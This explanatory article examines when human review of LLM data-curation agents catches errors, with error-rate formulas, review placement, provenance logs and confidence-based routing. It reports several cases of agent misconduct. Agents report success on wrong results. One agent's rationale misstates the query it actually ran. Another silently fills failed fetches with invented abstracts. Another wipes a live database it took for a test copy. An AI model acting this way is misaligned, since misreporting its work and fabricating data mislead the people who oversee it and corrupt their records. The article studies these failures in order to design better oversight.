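# Human review of LLM agents that curate, process and validate data: when it catches errors and when it is a formality

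## What a human check can change in an automated data pipeline

Data curation means collecting, selecting, cleaning, labelling and joining data for analysis or for training and testing computer models. Analysts long did most of this by hand, or with scripts written for one dataset at a time, but many now hand parts of it to LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and responds to written instructions. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it run code, read and write files, and choose its next step from the results. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts the work into data cleaning (standardising formats, correcting errors, filling gaps), data integration (matching records and columns from different sources) and data enrichment (adding labels and descriptions).

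These systems differ in how much they do alone. *Data Agents* (2026) proposes a scale from Level 0 (no autonomy) to Level 5 (full autonomy) and describes early Level 3 systems, which run whole data workflows under supervision. In practice, supervision often means a person looks at the result and accepts or corrects it.

Suppose an employee at a consumer-protection office asks an agent to merge complaint files from twelve branches, drop the rows with invalid dates, label each complaint by topic and save the result. Some minutes later, the agent reports that the job is complete and returns a table of 100,000 records, each with a date, branch, complaint text and label. The employee now has to decide what to do with the table.

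An agent's final message is weak evidence that its result is correct. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a data-analysis agent, DS-STAR, on 1,054 benchmark tasks and examined the 580 runs that scored zero. In 405 of those, which is 70% of the failed runs and 38% of all tasks, the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. An agent's explanation of its work can also mislead. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a case where the agent's rationale listed trial accounts as excluded, but the query that ran had included them.

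### Four kinds of error

The simplest error is a wrong value, such as the label "delivery" on a complaint about a double charge. A reviewer can see the mistake by reading the record itself. Most people who ask for human review probably have this kind of error in mind.

Missing records are harder to catch. Suppose the agent adds customer details with an inner join, which keeps only rows with a match in both tables. Complaints from people without a customer number disappear, and every remaining row looks fine. One of the agents that Yan and colleagues studied lost a year of data this way. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) calls such a result a "silent data subset" and notes that finding one takes explicit checks, domain knowledge or a trusted reference. Reading the remaining rows more carefully would not help, because the evidence is not on the screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework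 for human oversight, treats access to the relevant cues as a precondition for successful monitoring. Here, a count of rows per branch before and after the merge would provide that cue.

A reviewer can also correct a wrong rule that an agent has applied consistently. For example, one branch may write its dates month first while the agent's program reads all dates day first. The program then reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April when the branch meant 4 March, and it drops the row containing 03/14/2026 because that date is invalid under the rule. This one rule affects nearly all the records the branch sent. Some systems are designed to apply one set of rules to a whole table. In *TabClean* (2026), LLM agents write a cleaning program from a small annotated sample, and the system applies it to the full table without calling a model again. This makes cleaning cheap and repeatable, but it also repeats any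 mistakes in the program. A reviewer who compares a few dates with the original file and recognises the pattern can change one line and repair thousands of records. Correcting only the dates on the screen would leave the rest wrong.

Finally, every record can be right and present while the dataset is unfit for its purpose, because of problems that no single record shows. If one branch exports every phone call and another exports only closed cases, a chart of complaints per branch compares unlike things. If the office later trains a classifier on part of the table and tests it on the rest, and one customer's near-identical complaints appear in both parts, the test score will overstate how well the classifier performs. Curators of the animal-tracking dataset described in *Scrub Data* (2026) met both problems, as uneven recording rates and overlapping tracks.

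Software can catch some errors without a person. Yan and colleagues built a runtime that checks an agent's operations against what it has observed in the data. For example, it rejects a merge that pairs two five-row rankings without a key and would return 25 rows. Among delivered results, transformation errors fell from 12.4% to 3.7%. Scope or selection errors, such as using the wrong source or subset, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Whether a source or subset is wrong depends on what the requester wanted, so reviewers' time is better spent checking that than counting rows.

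### Describing a reviewer in two numbers

For errors visible in individual records, two rates describe how well a reviewer works. The detection rate is the share of wrong records reviewed that the reviewer marks as wrong. The overcorrection rate is the share of correct records reviewed that the reviewer wrongly changes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on people who review AI-suggested values, defines overcorrection the same way. It also defines "undercorrection", the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer accepts, which is one minus the detection rate.

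Neither number means much alone, since a reviewer who marks every record as wrong has a perfect detection rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which treats checking as a problem of telling signal from noise, similarly notes that a test of checking skill rewards suspicion if it scores only the errors caught.

Reviewers change correct records because unusual values can look like errors. A claim for €40,000 in a file of small purchases may be a typing error or a genuine expense, such as a new kitchen. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026) therefore separates detecting a possible issue from changing a value, and lets an agent repair a value, flag it, preserve it or refer it to a person. The study planted errors in financial, clinical and environmental data and scored detection by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of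 errors found with the share of flags that were right. The best LLM-based configuration scored 0.421, compared with 0.561 for a plain profiling program. A person with no clean reference faces the same ambiguity, though they may know more about which values are plausible.

Rubber-stamp approval is approval that a person would have given whether or not the work contained an error. In its pure form, the reviewer flags nothing and the data leave review unchanged. More generally, if a reviewer flags correct and wrong records at the same rate, the flags carry no information about where the errors are. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, offers a practical sign that an operator is not reviewing, which is that they never override a machine known to make errors. This sign is reliable only over enough records. If the agent errs in 1% of records,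 a batch of 50 will contain no errors about 60% of the time, so approving the whole batch does not show whether the reviewer checked the records. In a batch of 1,000, the chance of there being no errors is below one in 20,000.

### How many errors remain

Let e be the share of records that the agent gets wrong and r the share that a person reviews, chosen at random. Let d be the detection rate and o the overcorrection rate. The reviewer sees a share r of the wrong records and finds a share d of those, so a fraction rd of the agent's errors disappears and e(1 − rd) remains. The reviewer also sees a share r of the correct records, which make up 1 − e of the table, and spoils a share o of them. That adds (1 − e)ro. Together:

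remaining error rate = e(1 − rd) + (1 − e)ro

Suppose the employee reviews all 100,000 complaints, finds 80% of the wrong labels and wrongly changes 2% of the correct ones.

| Agent's error rate | Errors before review | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 3,800 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| 2.44% | 2,440 | 488 | 1,951 | 2,439 |
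| 1% | 1,000 | 200 | 1,980 | 2,180 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The review removes a net 2,100 errors when the agent gets 5% of records wrong, but the same review more than doubles the number of errors when the agent gets only 1% wrong.

Review breaks even when the errors it removes equal the errors it adds, that is, when erd = (1 − e)ro. The share reviewed cancels out, which leaves

e/(1 − e) = o/d

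With these rates, the right-hand side is 0.025, so e is about 2.4%. Below that error rate, random review adds more errors than it removes, and reviewing fewer records only limits the damage. At a 1% error rate, reviewing a fifth of the table raises the number of errors from 1,000 to 1,236.

Factory engineers described the same effect long before LLMs. *A Study on Overestimating a Given Fraction Defective by an Imperfect Inspector* (Yang and Chang, 2014) cites an earlier proof by Yang that inspection followed by rework always raises the share of defective items if that share starts below a certain value, which depends on the inspector's two error rates and the quality of the rework. It also reports that an inspector of display backlights in Korea rejected an estimated 0.86% of good items and passed an estimated 4.5% of bad ones. Someone who reviewed an agent's data with those error rates would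 make it worse if the agent's error rate were below about 0.9%. Better reviewers lower this threshold, but it reaches zero only if they never change correct data to incorrect data.

Some analyses leave out reviewer error. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that human reviewers always label correctly, a deliberate simplification that makes the effect of its selection rules easier to see. Under this assumption, d is 1 and o is 0, so the formula reduces to e(1 − r) and more review is always better. The assumption is harmless when comparing selection rules, but it is misleading when deciding whether to review at all.

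The formula above also assumes, optimistically, that the reviewer correctly fixes every error they detect. In the complaints table, this means replacing "delivery" with the right label rather than another wrong one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error checking in the US food-assistance programme and models detection and correction separately. Software flags an existing error with a probability of 80%, and a person then corrects it with a probability of 80%. Cutting either probability to 60% worsened the results by a similar amount. Under a combination of AI-guided and ordinary review, 25 jurisdictions reached the target with weaker flagging and 24 with weaker correction. If the employee in the example fixed only 80% of the errors found, the effective detection rate would drop from 0.8 to 0.64. The review would then leave 3,700 errors instead of the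 2,900 shown in the table, and the break-even point would rise to about 3%.

The formula also gives every error the same weight. An office may care much more about an overlooked safety complaint than about a billing complaint filed under the wrong topic. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a needless change, the break-even rate falls to about 0.25%, and reviewing the 1% agent becomes worthwhile. In addition, d is an average over errors of unequal difficulty. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, reviewers caught 82% of misspelt values but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules to spot.

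The formula covers only the 100,000 rows in the table, so it doesn't account for missing records, such as those the join removed, or for faults in the dataset as a whole.

### Why a better agent makes the same review less useful

When the agent's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the reviewer has far fewer errors to find and slightly more correct records to change by mistake. The reviewer now removes 800 errors instead of 4,000 and introduces 1,980 instead of 1,900. The better agent would cut the errors in the table by 80% without review, but with review it cuts them by only 25%, because the reviewer's own mistakes keep the total near 2%. The review log gives little warning of this, because its 2,780 changes look like diligent work even though 1,980 of them are wrong.

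The example so far assumes that the reviewer's performance stays constant as the agent improves, but real reviewers probably get worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that greater accuracy makes the remaining errors rarer and that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. Reviewers may also put in less effort. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If detection fell to 50%, the break-even point in the example would rise to 3.8% while the agent's error rate was falling.

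Even a reviewer who never spoils a correct record can spend more time checking than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search that takes time and assumes that every repair is sound. In this model, checking is worthwhile only above a certain error rate, which equals the average time needed to find an error divided by the difference between the time lost to a missed error and the time needed to repair one. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it loses 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. When the AI's error rate is above that threshold, a worker who judges the rate correctly and checks the optimal amount still lets errors through at 0.85%, so a better AI shortens the work without improving its quality. These results are theoretical, and Lijo tested two of the predictions only on an AI reviewer. When the prompt understated the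 drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, that reviewer checked 7 fewer of 9 figures and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

Broader evidence points the same way. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continuously updated meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration, finds that people with AI outperform people alone by about half a standard deviation, across 1,955 measured effects. In the 171 cases where researchers had also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. The results vary widely between tasks and don't measure data review. But an office that already has an agent needs to know whether adding a reviewer improves on the agent alone, which a comparison with unaided people can't show.

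Reviewers can leave fewer errors without becoming more skilled if they demand more evidence before changing a record. In the standard model of signal detection, this threshold is separate from the ability to tell right from wrong. A reviewer as able as the employee above, but strict enough to change only 0.5% of correct records, would still catch about 63% of the wrong ones. With the 1% agent, such a review would leave about 870 errors instead of 2,180, which is fewer than the 1,000 present before review. With the 5% agent, it would leave about 2,350. People may not shift their threshold as neatly as the model implies, but it takes almost no effort to try instructing them to change a label only on clear evidence and to flag doubtful ones without altering them.

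### Correcting the data and answering for it

An office may want a person involved for reasons other than reducing errors. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a human in an automated process. These include correcting errors, slowing the process down, giving reasons to the people it affects, and being accountable for the outcome. They argue that judging whether the human improves the system requires first knowing which role the human is meant to fill.

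Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud without human involvement, and an audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. When a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but with error rates that high, almost any attentive reviewer is far above the break-even point.

A human check can also make someone accountable for the output, and that person can be useful without correcting any labels. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, requires a named human owner for every AI output. Bara argues that otherwise nobody clearly owns the result when something goes wrong, and teams learn to avoid blame. The framework has not been field-tested, but this reasoning is sound enough for the complaints table. Somebody has to decide whether the table is good enough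 to publish, answer the branch manager who finds 400 complaints missing, and withdraw the file if the dates turn out to be wrong. If the agent's error rate is 1%, the owner might sensibly inspect the date rule and the row counts, look at a random sample to judge overall quality, and leave the individual labels alone.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that a human in the loop might legitimately be held responsible for a decision when that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Without these, the person becomes what other scholars call a "liability sponge", blamed for outcomes beyond their control, or a "moral crumple zone", blamed in place of the system and its designers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements are prone to failures that are often outside the human's control, and warns against scapegoating. An employee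 who receives 100,000 finished rows, no original files and one afternoon to sign off cannot know about the missing complaints, so the office would be wrong to blame that employee for them on the basis of a signature.

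## Where review is placed, and what makes a correction possible

The employee who received 100,000 finished rows was brought in at the last point where anyone could intervene. The office could have asked for a decision earlier, when the agent proposed a plan, when it had written its cleaning script, or when it was about to delete something. Someone could also have read individual records along the way. The point at which a person reviews the work affects which errors they can notice and how hard those errors are to correct.

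| Point of review | What the reviewer sees | Errors that show there | What an objection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The proposed steps and rules, before anything runs | Wrong rules; a design that won't suit the purpose | A few sentences |
| Transformation script | The code and, ideally, its effect on real files | Wrong rules; steps that drop records | An edit and a rerun |
| Consequential action | One request, such as a deletion or an export | Loss of records, if the request gives the number affected | Little beforehand, possibly a great deal afterwards |
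| Individual records | Rows, labels or extracted values, preferably beside their source | Wrong values; patterns that point to a wrong rule | One correction per record, or a return to the script |
| Release | The finished dataset, with counts, charts and a comparison with the last version | Missing records; faults in the dataset as a whole | A delay and a rerun, if nobody has used the data yet |

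These estimates apply only if the office still has the original files and scripts. Without them, an objection to the date rule at release means starting the job again, so an employee with one afternoon has a strong reason to approve the table.

### Reviewing the plan and the script

A reviewer who sees an agent's plan can change a rule before the agent applies it to any data. In the case study in *Scrub Data*, which proposes a framework for curating data with coding agents, a curator wanted to thin 89 million animal-tracking positions to one GPS position per animal per hour and asked the agent to suggest a method first. The agent advised against keeping one position per clock hour, since that could keep positions from 10:59 and 11:00, and proposed a minimum gap of 60 minutes. The curator asked for half an hour of tolerance either way. The agent then proposed keeping the position closest to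 60 minutes after the previous one, within a window of 30 to 90 minutes. It also asked which sensor types to include, and the curator chose GPS only.

Plans leave out cases that nobody thought of. The agent's question about sensors concerned files with a column for the sensor type, but the script it then wrote also removes every row from files without that column. That choice is defensible, because nothing in such a file confirms that a position came from GPS, but a curator who had approved only the plan would not know about it. The script's summary lists the files left with no rows, so a reviewer could notice the problem in seconds without reading the code.

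Many subject experts can't read code. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026), a paper on data platforms that people and agents share, points out that the same code may behave differently depending on the data it receives. A correct script can therefore still fail on unexpected data, and a reviewer learns more from a script together with its output than from the script alone. *TabClean* automates part of this check. It runs each program the LLM writes in an isolated environment, scores it against the annotated sample, and keeps the best program so far, because later attempts are sometimes worse.

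The office could do something similar by hand. An employee could copy 20 dates from each branch's original file, write down what each one means, and compare those 240 answers with the script's output. The mismatches would show which branch writes the month first.

### Keeping every version

Most of the cost of a late objection comes from having to reconstruct what happened. *Scrub Data* reduces that cost with a provenance record, a log from which anyone can rebuild each version of the dataset from the raw data. It works as follows:

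1. The user loads the raw files, which become the first version of the dataset.
2. The user asks the agent for a change. The agent doesn't edit the files. It writes a self-contained Python script and submits it to a server.
3. The server runs the script on the current version and writes the result as a new version. If the script stops with an error, the server creates no new version.
4. The server stores the script with the original request, the name of the person who made it and a list of the affected files.
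5. The user inspects the result on screen, using maps, charts or buttons that the agent builds on request.
6. To undo a change, the user moves a pointer back to an earlier version. This deletes nothing, and new work from that point starts a separate branch of the history.

If an employee finds the date error three steps later, the office can return to the version before the date step, correct one line and rerun the later scripts. This works only if the later corrections are scripts too, because a rerun would lose anything that someone had typed directly into the table. The curators dealt with this by having the agent build buttons for common decisions, such as removing an animal with a faulty track. Each click produced a script, and a pop-up had fields for the curator's name and a reason.

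The case study took place in March 2026, with the coding agent Codex and the model GPT-5.4. Two curators began with 234 studies and 89 million positions. Thinning left 14 million. They then capped each animal's record at two years of hourly positions and drew up to 15 animals per study at random, which left 5.9 million. They went through the studies one at a time on an interactive map, removed unusable tracks and kept up to six animals from each. The final dataset has about 2.6 million positions (the abstract gives 2.5 million) from 807 animals of 110 species. The work took three days.

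The curators used the map to find the uneven recording rates and overlapping tracks mentioned earlier. Thinning dealt with the uneven rates. To deal with the overlap, they gave animals from the same subpopulation the same cutoff date between training and test data. However, the agent had built the map, so a bug in the map could have hidden the errors the curators were looking for. Plotting a few tracks with known faults would be an easy way to check for such a bug.

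*Scrub Data* shows that people can make and document such decisions quickly, but it didn't measure how many errors the curators detected, because nobody planted known errors or had a second team repeat the work. The server's own test checks only that the script finished and that the output files exist, so a script with the wrong date rule would pass.

The agent works in the same folder as the files and has written instructions to use the server, but the framework cannot guarantee that it won't change a file directly. The curators never saw this happen, but they recommend secure backups and suggest removing the agent once the process is settled. For stronger protection, an office can store the originals where the agent has read-only access.

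### Asking for approval only when an action matters

People tend to pay less attention as approval requests accumulate, so it helps to require approval only for actions with serious consequences. In *NeuroPilot*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent system designed this way. It converts, processes and checks brain scans, and they have used it on 17 research cohorts with more than 123,000 participants.

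Code handles the routine checks. Before each stage, a script confirms that the necessary input files exist, and afterwards it looks for the expected outputs. A "drop-check" looks for types of scan lost during conversion. The agent must ask a person before it deletes or overwrites data, launches a large batch of jobs, switches to a fallback tool or a different modelling recipe, dismisses a participant from the dataset, or exports the quality-control results. Dismissing a participant adds them to a list that later steps exclude, but doesn't delete their scans. To export the results, the reviewer enters a name and an institutional ID, which the system appends to a permanent log.

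The file checks matter because a program can report success even when its output is invalid. Chen and colleagues converted scans from 1,600 participants with the agent and again with a fixed set of rules. Both methods finished without an error code for every participant, but the agent produced valid output for only 94.9% of them and the rules for 86.6%. In one cohort, hidden characters in the files had corrupted the metadata, and later programs skipped the affected scans without a warning. A person who approved an export because every job had finished would have lost those scans. Similarly, of the 12 finished repair jobs listed on one of the system's dashboards, 10 left the measure of defects unchanged.

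To test the quality control, Chen and colleagues planted defects in 400 scans and left 100 intact. The agent flagged between 81% and 99% of the defects, depending on the stage and severity, and flagged none of the intact scans. These are good results for the automatic checks, but nobody tested whether the people at the approval points would have stopped a bad deletion or export.

A smaller comparison did involve a human expert, who agreed with the agent on 80–90% of judgements across 50 scans. Where the agent had failed a scan and the expert had passed it, three other experts agreed with the agent. This suggests people miss defects in scans. It can't show how often the agent misses defects that people would catch, which would require rechecking the scans the agent had passed.

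An approval point also needs someone who can judge the request. At a 2026 workshop for people who curate biological databases, the organisers switched off permission prompts because most participants couldn't assess the agent's commands. Instead, they limited the damage a bad command could do by giving each participant a separate workspace and connecting the agent only to a test copy of the curation system.

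### A complete table with invented contents

*Agents for Everyone* (Carbon, Moxon and colleagues, 2026) describes that workshop, which had 37 participants from the Gene Ontology Consortium. The consortium maintains a database of what genes do, and its curators read papers to decide which functions to record. In one exercise, participants gave the agent a list of papers with their identifiers and asked it to add each paper's abstract to a table.

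The agent was supposed to fetch the abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. The connection sometimes failed, perhaps because so many people were using it at once, and the agent switched to another source that cut the text short. It filled in the missing text from its training data without telling the user. The table looked complete, and the invented passages read like real abstracts.

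Many of the curators noticed the invented abstract, which is encouraging, but Carbon and colleagues give no count, so the detection rate is unknown. The curators were also experts in an exercise meant to teach them to verify an agent's output, and they may have checked more carefully than they would in routine work. The session logs would not have alerted anyone, because they recorded errors in 1% of tool calls and an invented abstract doesn't count as a tool error.

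The organisers had given the agent lookup tools and thought these would be enough. In their own work they also use deterministic checks, which are programs that apply fixed rules, to examine the agent's output before it finishes its turn. They left these checks out of the workshop to keep it simple. A program could have fetched each abstract again and compared it with the text in the table. Checking only that the identifiers existed would not have caught the false text, because the identifiers beside it were real ones from the participants' list.

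Letting an agent leave a gap also helps. In *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) tell their agent to mark missing information instead of writing something plausible. Their system drafts software design documents, a task quite different from data curation, but the order of checks would suit both. The agent may refer only to components listed in a shared catalogue, a program flags any name that is not in it, and two people in different roles then approve the draft. Of 13 practitioners they interviewed, 11 rejected using the agent's output without human review. One warned that polished documents might tempt reviewers to skip the review.

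### What to leave to code

Code should do the checks that have a definite answer and need a complete pass through the data, because a person reading rows would do them slowly and badly. For the complaints table, a schema check would confirm that every column is present, that the date column contains only dates and that every label comes from the approved list. A row count for each branch would confirm that the rows received equal the rows kept plus the rows dropped, with a reason for each drop. Other checks would look up every complaint number in the original files and find complaints that appear twice.

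These checks raise questions that only someone who knows the subject can answer. The count might show that 400 complaints were dropped because they had no customer number. Code can find them, but the office has to decide whether anonymous complaints belong in the table. Two nearly identical complaints might be the same complaint copied by accident, or they might come from a customer who was charged twice and wrote twice. A sudden rise in complaints might be due to a software fault or a real scandal.

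A rule can also be wrong even when it runs correctly. One of the fixed rules that Chen and colleagues tested excluded all scans tagged "derived", a plausible way to keep only original images, and so discarded an entire cohort. Formal checks on the output can miss errors too. In another part of the project, the system misaligned scans of infants from one type of scanner, but the resulting tables of brain connections passed the automatic checks on the tables themselves.

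In the results from Fadlallah, the plain profiling program that outperformed the LLM agents still found only 48% of the planted errors, although most were simple ones such as missing values, impossible numbers and duplicate rows. Of its proposed repairs, 77% concerned a value that did need repair, but none contained the right replacement. On the original data it took less than a tenth of a second, compared with 139 seconds for the most elaborate agent. General-purpose checks like these are so fast that there is no reason not to run them first, but a table that passes them may still contain errors.

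Someone who knows the data should therefore write the checks, or at least approve them, before the agent starts. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025) proposes this order for repairing a broken data pipeline. An engineer first writes acceptance criteria as a program, the agent then works on a separate copy, the platform runs the program, and the engineer reviews whatever passes. Writing the criteria in advance also prevents anyone from adjusting them to fit the agent's result.

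### Holding back the release

A review at release works best if nobody can use the new data until the review is over. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial data platform that borrows branching from software development. The agent works on a branch, which behaves like a private copy of the whole database but shares all unchanged files with the original. The public version stays the same until a person approves the branch. A merge then makes all the new tables public at once, so nobody can read a new complaints table alongside last month's customer table.

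The reviewer can then compare the two versions as a whole. If an office had 9,000 complaints in the old version and has 8,600 in the new one, the reviewer knows where to look for missing records. Acting on an objection takes only the time needed to repair the new version, since nothing public has changed. Wrong labels are harder to find at this stage, so the reviewer will need to read a selection of records.

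Sheng and colleagues found a loophole in this arrangement by modelling the platform mathematically. When a job fails halfway, its unfinished branch stays open so someone can investigate. Another agent could start from that branch, finish its own work and merge the result, carrying the half-updated tables into the public version. A reviewer should therefore check where a branch began as well as what changed on it.

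They also expect verification to become the bottleneck. Users of the platform create hundreds of thousands of branches a week. Spending ten minutes on each of 100,000 branches would occupy more than 400 full-time employees for a week. Agents can abandon most branches without anyone reading them, but at this volume review has to concentrate on what the organisation will publish. Sheng and colleagues have experimented with letting users query unmerged branches for quick, partial answers. This saves time, but people then act on data before anyone has reviewed it.

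### Why undo cannot always replace approval

If every change can be undone, an office might let the agent work freely and check the results later. *GoEX* (2024), an early design for running LLM agents, called this "post-facto validation" and proposed two safeguards, undoing actions and limiting the damage they can do. This approach has advantages for data curation because a person can judge a finished table more easily than a command that has not run yet, and most cleaning steps are easy to repeat on a saved copy.

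Restoring an old state is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because it can erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the saved original. This erased the later edit in all eight trials. Merging the versions preserved it when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they were on the same line the program had to stop and leave the decision to a person. These were small, constructed trials, but the complaints table could easily lose edits the same way. If the office restored Monday's version on Wednesday, it would erase any notes a branch manager had added on Tuesday.

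Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for a full restoration. Someone must have recorded the previous state completely, the person or agent undoing the change must have the authority to write it back, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the changed data. The first condition failed in a case described in a Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). An agent mistook a live database for a test copy and wiped it, and backups recovered only part of the data.

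It is also hard to tell in advance which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted recoverability ratings for 536 tools that agents can use, and one of them then reviewed a selection using AI suggestions. The reviewer's rating matched the draft in 75 of 148 cases and was in a less recoverable class in 67 of the other 73.

An error can be reversed only after somebody notices it. Suppose people notice half of the serious errors before anyone uses the data, and restoration then works 95% of the time. The office can reverse 47.5% of those errors in time. If restoration always worked, this would rise only to 50%, while noticing 80% of the errors would raise it to 76%. The 400 complaints that disappeared in the join could remain in an old version for years without anyone restoring them, because nobody knew they were missing.

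Restoring the table also doesn't correct data that have already left the office in a published chart, a letter to a customer or a spreadsheet on someone else's computer. If the office has trained a classifier on the faulty table, it has to retrain the classifier. A provenance record helps establish which version was wrong, but the office also needs a list of who received it.

Reversibility is especially useful when a reviewer's objection is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents whose users falsely accused them of mistakes, and found that the agents often damaged correct work as a result. One remedy, requiring the agent to find new, checkable evidence before reversing anything it had already verified, reduced the harm from 32.0 to 12.6 on the study's summary score, where lower is better. A reviewer who wrongly insists that a branch writes the day first could spoil thousands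 of dates with one message. If the agent has to check the original file before changing them, it can point out the conflict, and if it changes the dates anyway, the office can restore the earlier version.

For the complaints table, the agent could reasonably merge, clean and label the data on a separate branch without asking permission at each step, since the office can discard the branch. It should ask before it deletes an original file, sends data to anyone outside the office or replaces the public table.

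## Choosing which records a person sees

Working on a separate branch protects the public table, but someone still has to decide whether 100,000 new labels are good enough to publish. The employee can't read them all in an afternoon, and a random selection would consist mostly of correct labels. A routing rule determines which records go to a person and which the office accepts automatically. It is meant to send as many of the errors as possible to a person.

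### Sending the least certain records to people

Many routing rules rely on the model's confidence in each label. They work roughly as follows:

1. The model labels every record.
2. Each label gets a confidence score. Some systems ask the model to state a number from 0 to 100, and others read the probability that the model assigned to the label internally.
3. People check a sample of the labels, which shows how often the model is wrong at each level of confidence.
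4. The office uses those results to set a threshold.
5. Labels above the threshold go straight into the table, and people review the rest.

Suppose the agent gets 5% of the complaint labels wrong, and the reviewer again catches 80% of wrong labels and wrongly changes 2% of correct ones. The office sends the reviewer the least certain 10% of records, and these 10,000 records contain 60% of the errors. The reviewer fixes 2,400 of the 3,000 wrong labels, misses 600, and introduces 140 errors among the 7,000 correct labels. Another 2,000 wrong labels enter the table unreviewed. This leaves 2,740 errors, compared with 2,900 when the reviewer checks everything, and the reviewer reads only a tenth as many records.

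Reviewing fewer records can leave fewer errors because this reviewer adds more errors than they remove when under about 2.4% of the records are wrong. Of the records routed to the reviewer, 30% are wrong, so review helps a great deal. Only 2.2% of the other 90,000 records are wrong, and reviewing them too would remove 1,600 errors and add 1,760.

The number of errors remaining depends on how well the confidence scores identify them. If the tenth of records routed to a person contains a share s of the errors, the number remaining is 5,200 − 4,100s.

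| Share of errors in the routed 10% | Errors nobody sees | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no better than chance) | 4,500 | 4,790 |
| 30% | 3,500 | 3,970 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 3,150 |
| 56% | 2,200 | 2,904 |
| 60% | 2,000 | 2,740 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,920 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,100 |

Routing leaves fewer errors than full review only above about 56%. An office might still prefer routing below that point, since at 50% it would leave 250 more errors but require people to read 90,000 fewer records.

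Routing is especially useful with a good agent. When only 1% of labels are wrong, reviewing everything raises the number of errors from 1,000 to 2,180. If the routed tenth holds 60% of the original errors, 6% of its labels are wrong, and reviewing only that tenth lowers the total to 708. Reviewing it reduces errors as long as it holds more than about 24% of them.

These figures assume that the reviewer performs as well on the routed records as on others, which is probably too generous. A complaint that the model labels with low confidence may be vague or cover two topics, and a person may struggle with it too. In the 5% example, if the reviewer caught only 60% of the errors in the routed records, 3,340 errors would remain, and full review would again leave fewer.

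### Confident errors

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 90% of the labels with 90% confidence are right. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups labels into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, giving more weight to bins with more labels. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

If the scores were calibrated, the office could set the threshold from the reviewer's two rates alone. It would send a person every label with confidence below about 97.6%, because the chance of an error is then above the break-even point of 2.4%.

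Routing can also work with poor calibration if wrong labels tend to get lower scores than right ones. For example, a model might give 99% confidence to labels that are right 95% of the time, and 90% to labels that are right half the time. The checked sample would reveal this, and the office could set the threshold between the two scores. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that badly calibrated confidence can still guide the choice of records for an audit. Wrong labels with the same high scores as right ones are a harder problem, because no threshold separates them.

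In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked 19 recent LLMs to label 7,977 items from 18 tasks, such as recognising misinformation or politeness, and to state how confident they were in each label. The table gives the median results of five of those models across the 15 main tasks.

| Model | Calibration error | Labels with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy of those labels |
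|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol and a threshold of 90%, people would review about a quarter of the labels on a typical task, and about a quarter of the accepted labels would be wrong. With Fable 5.1, far fewer accepted labels would be wrong, but people would have to review about 80% of the labels. Some of the labels counted as wrong are disputable, because trained annotators disagree about concepts such as politeness and only one label per item was treated as correct. Complaint topics are probably easier to label.

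The same study tested Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev gave at least 90% confidence to 78% of the items, but only 38% of those labels were right. Its accuracy on the whole task was 37%, so a high-confidence label was barely more likely to be right than the average label. Ibrahim and Zaki had expected Jev's calibration to be worse on a task about Indian English dialect, but it was best calibrated on that task. A test on one kind of label therefore gives an office little evidence about the next, and the complaints table needs its own checked sample.

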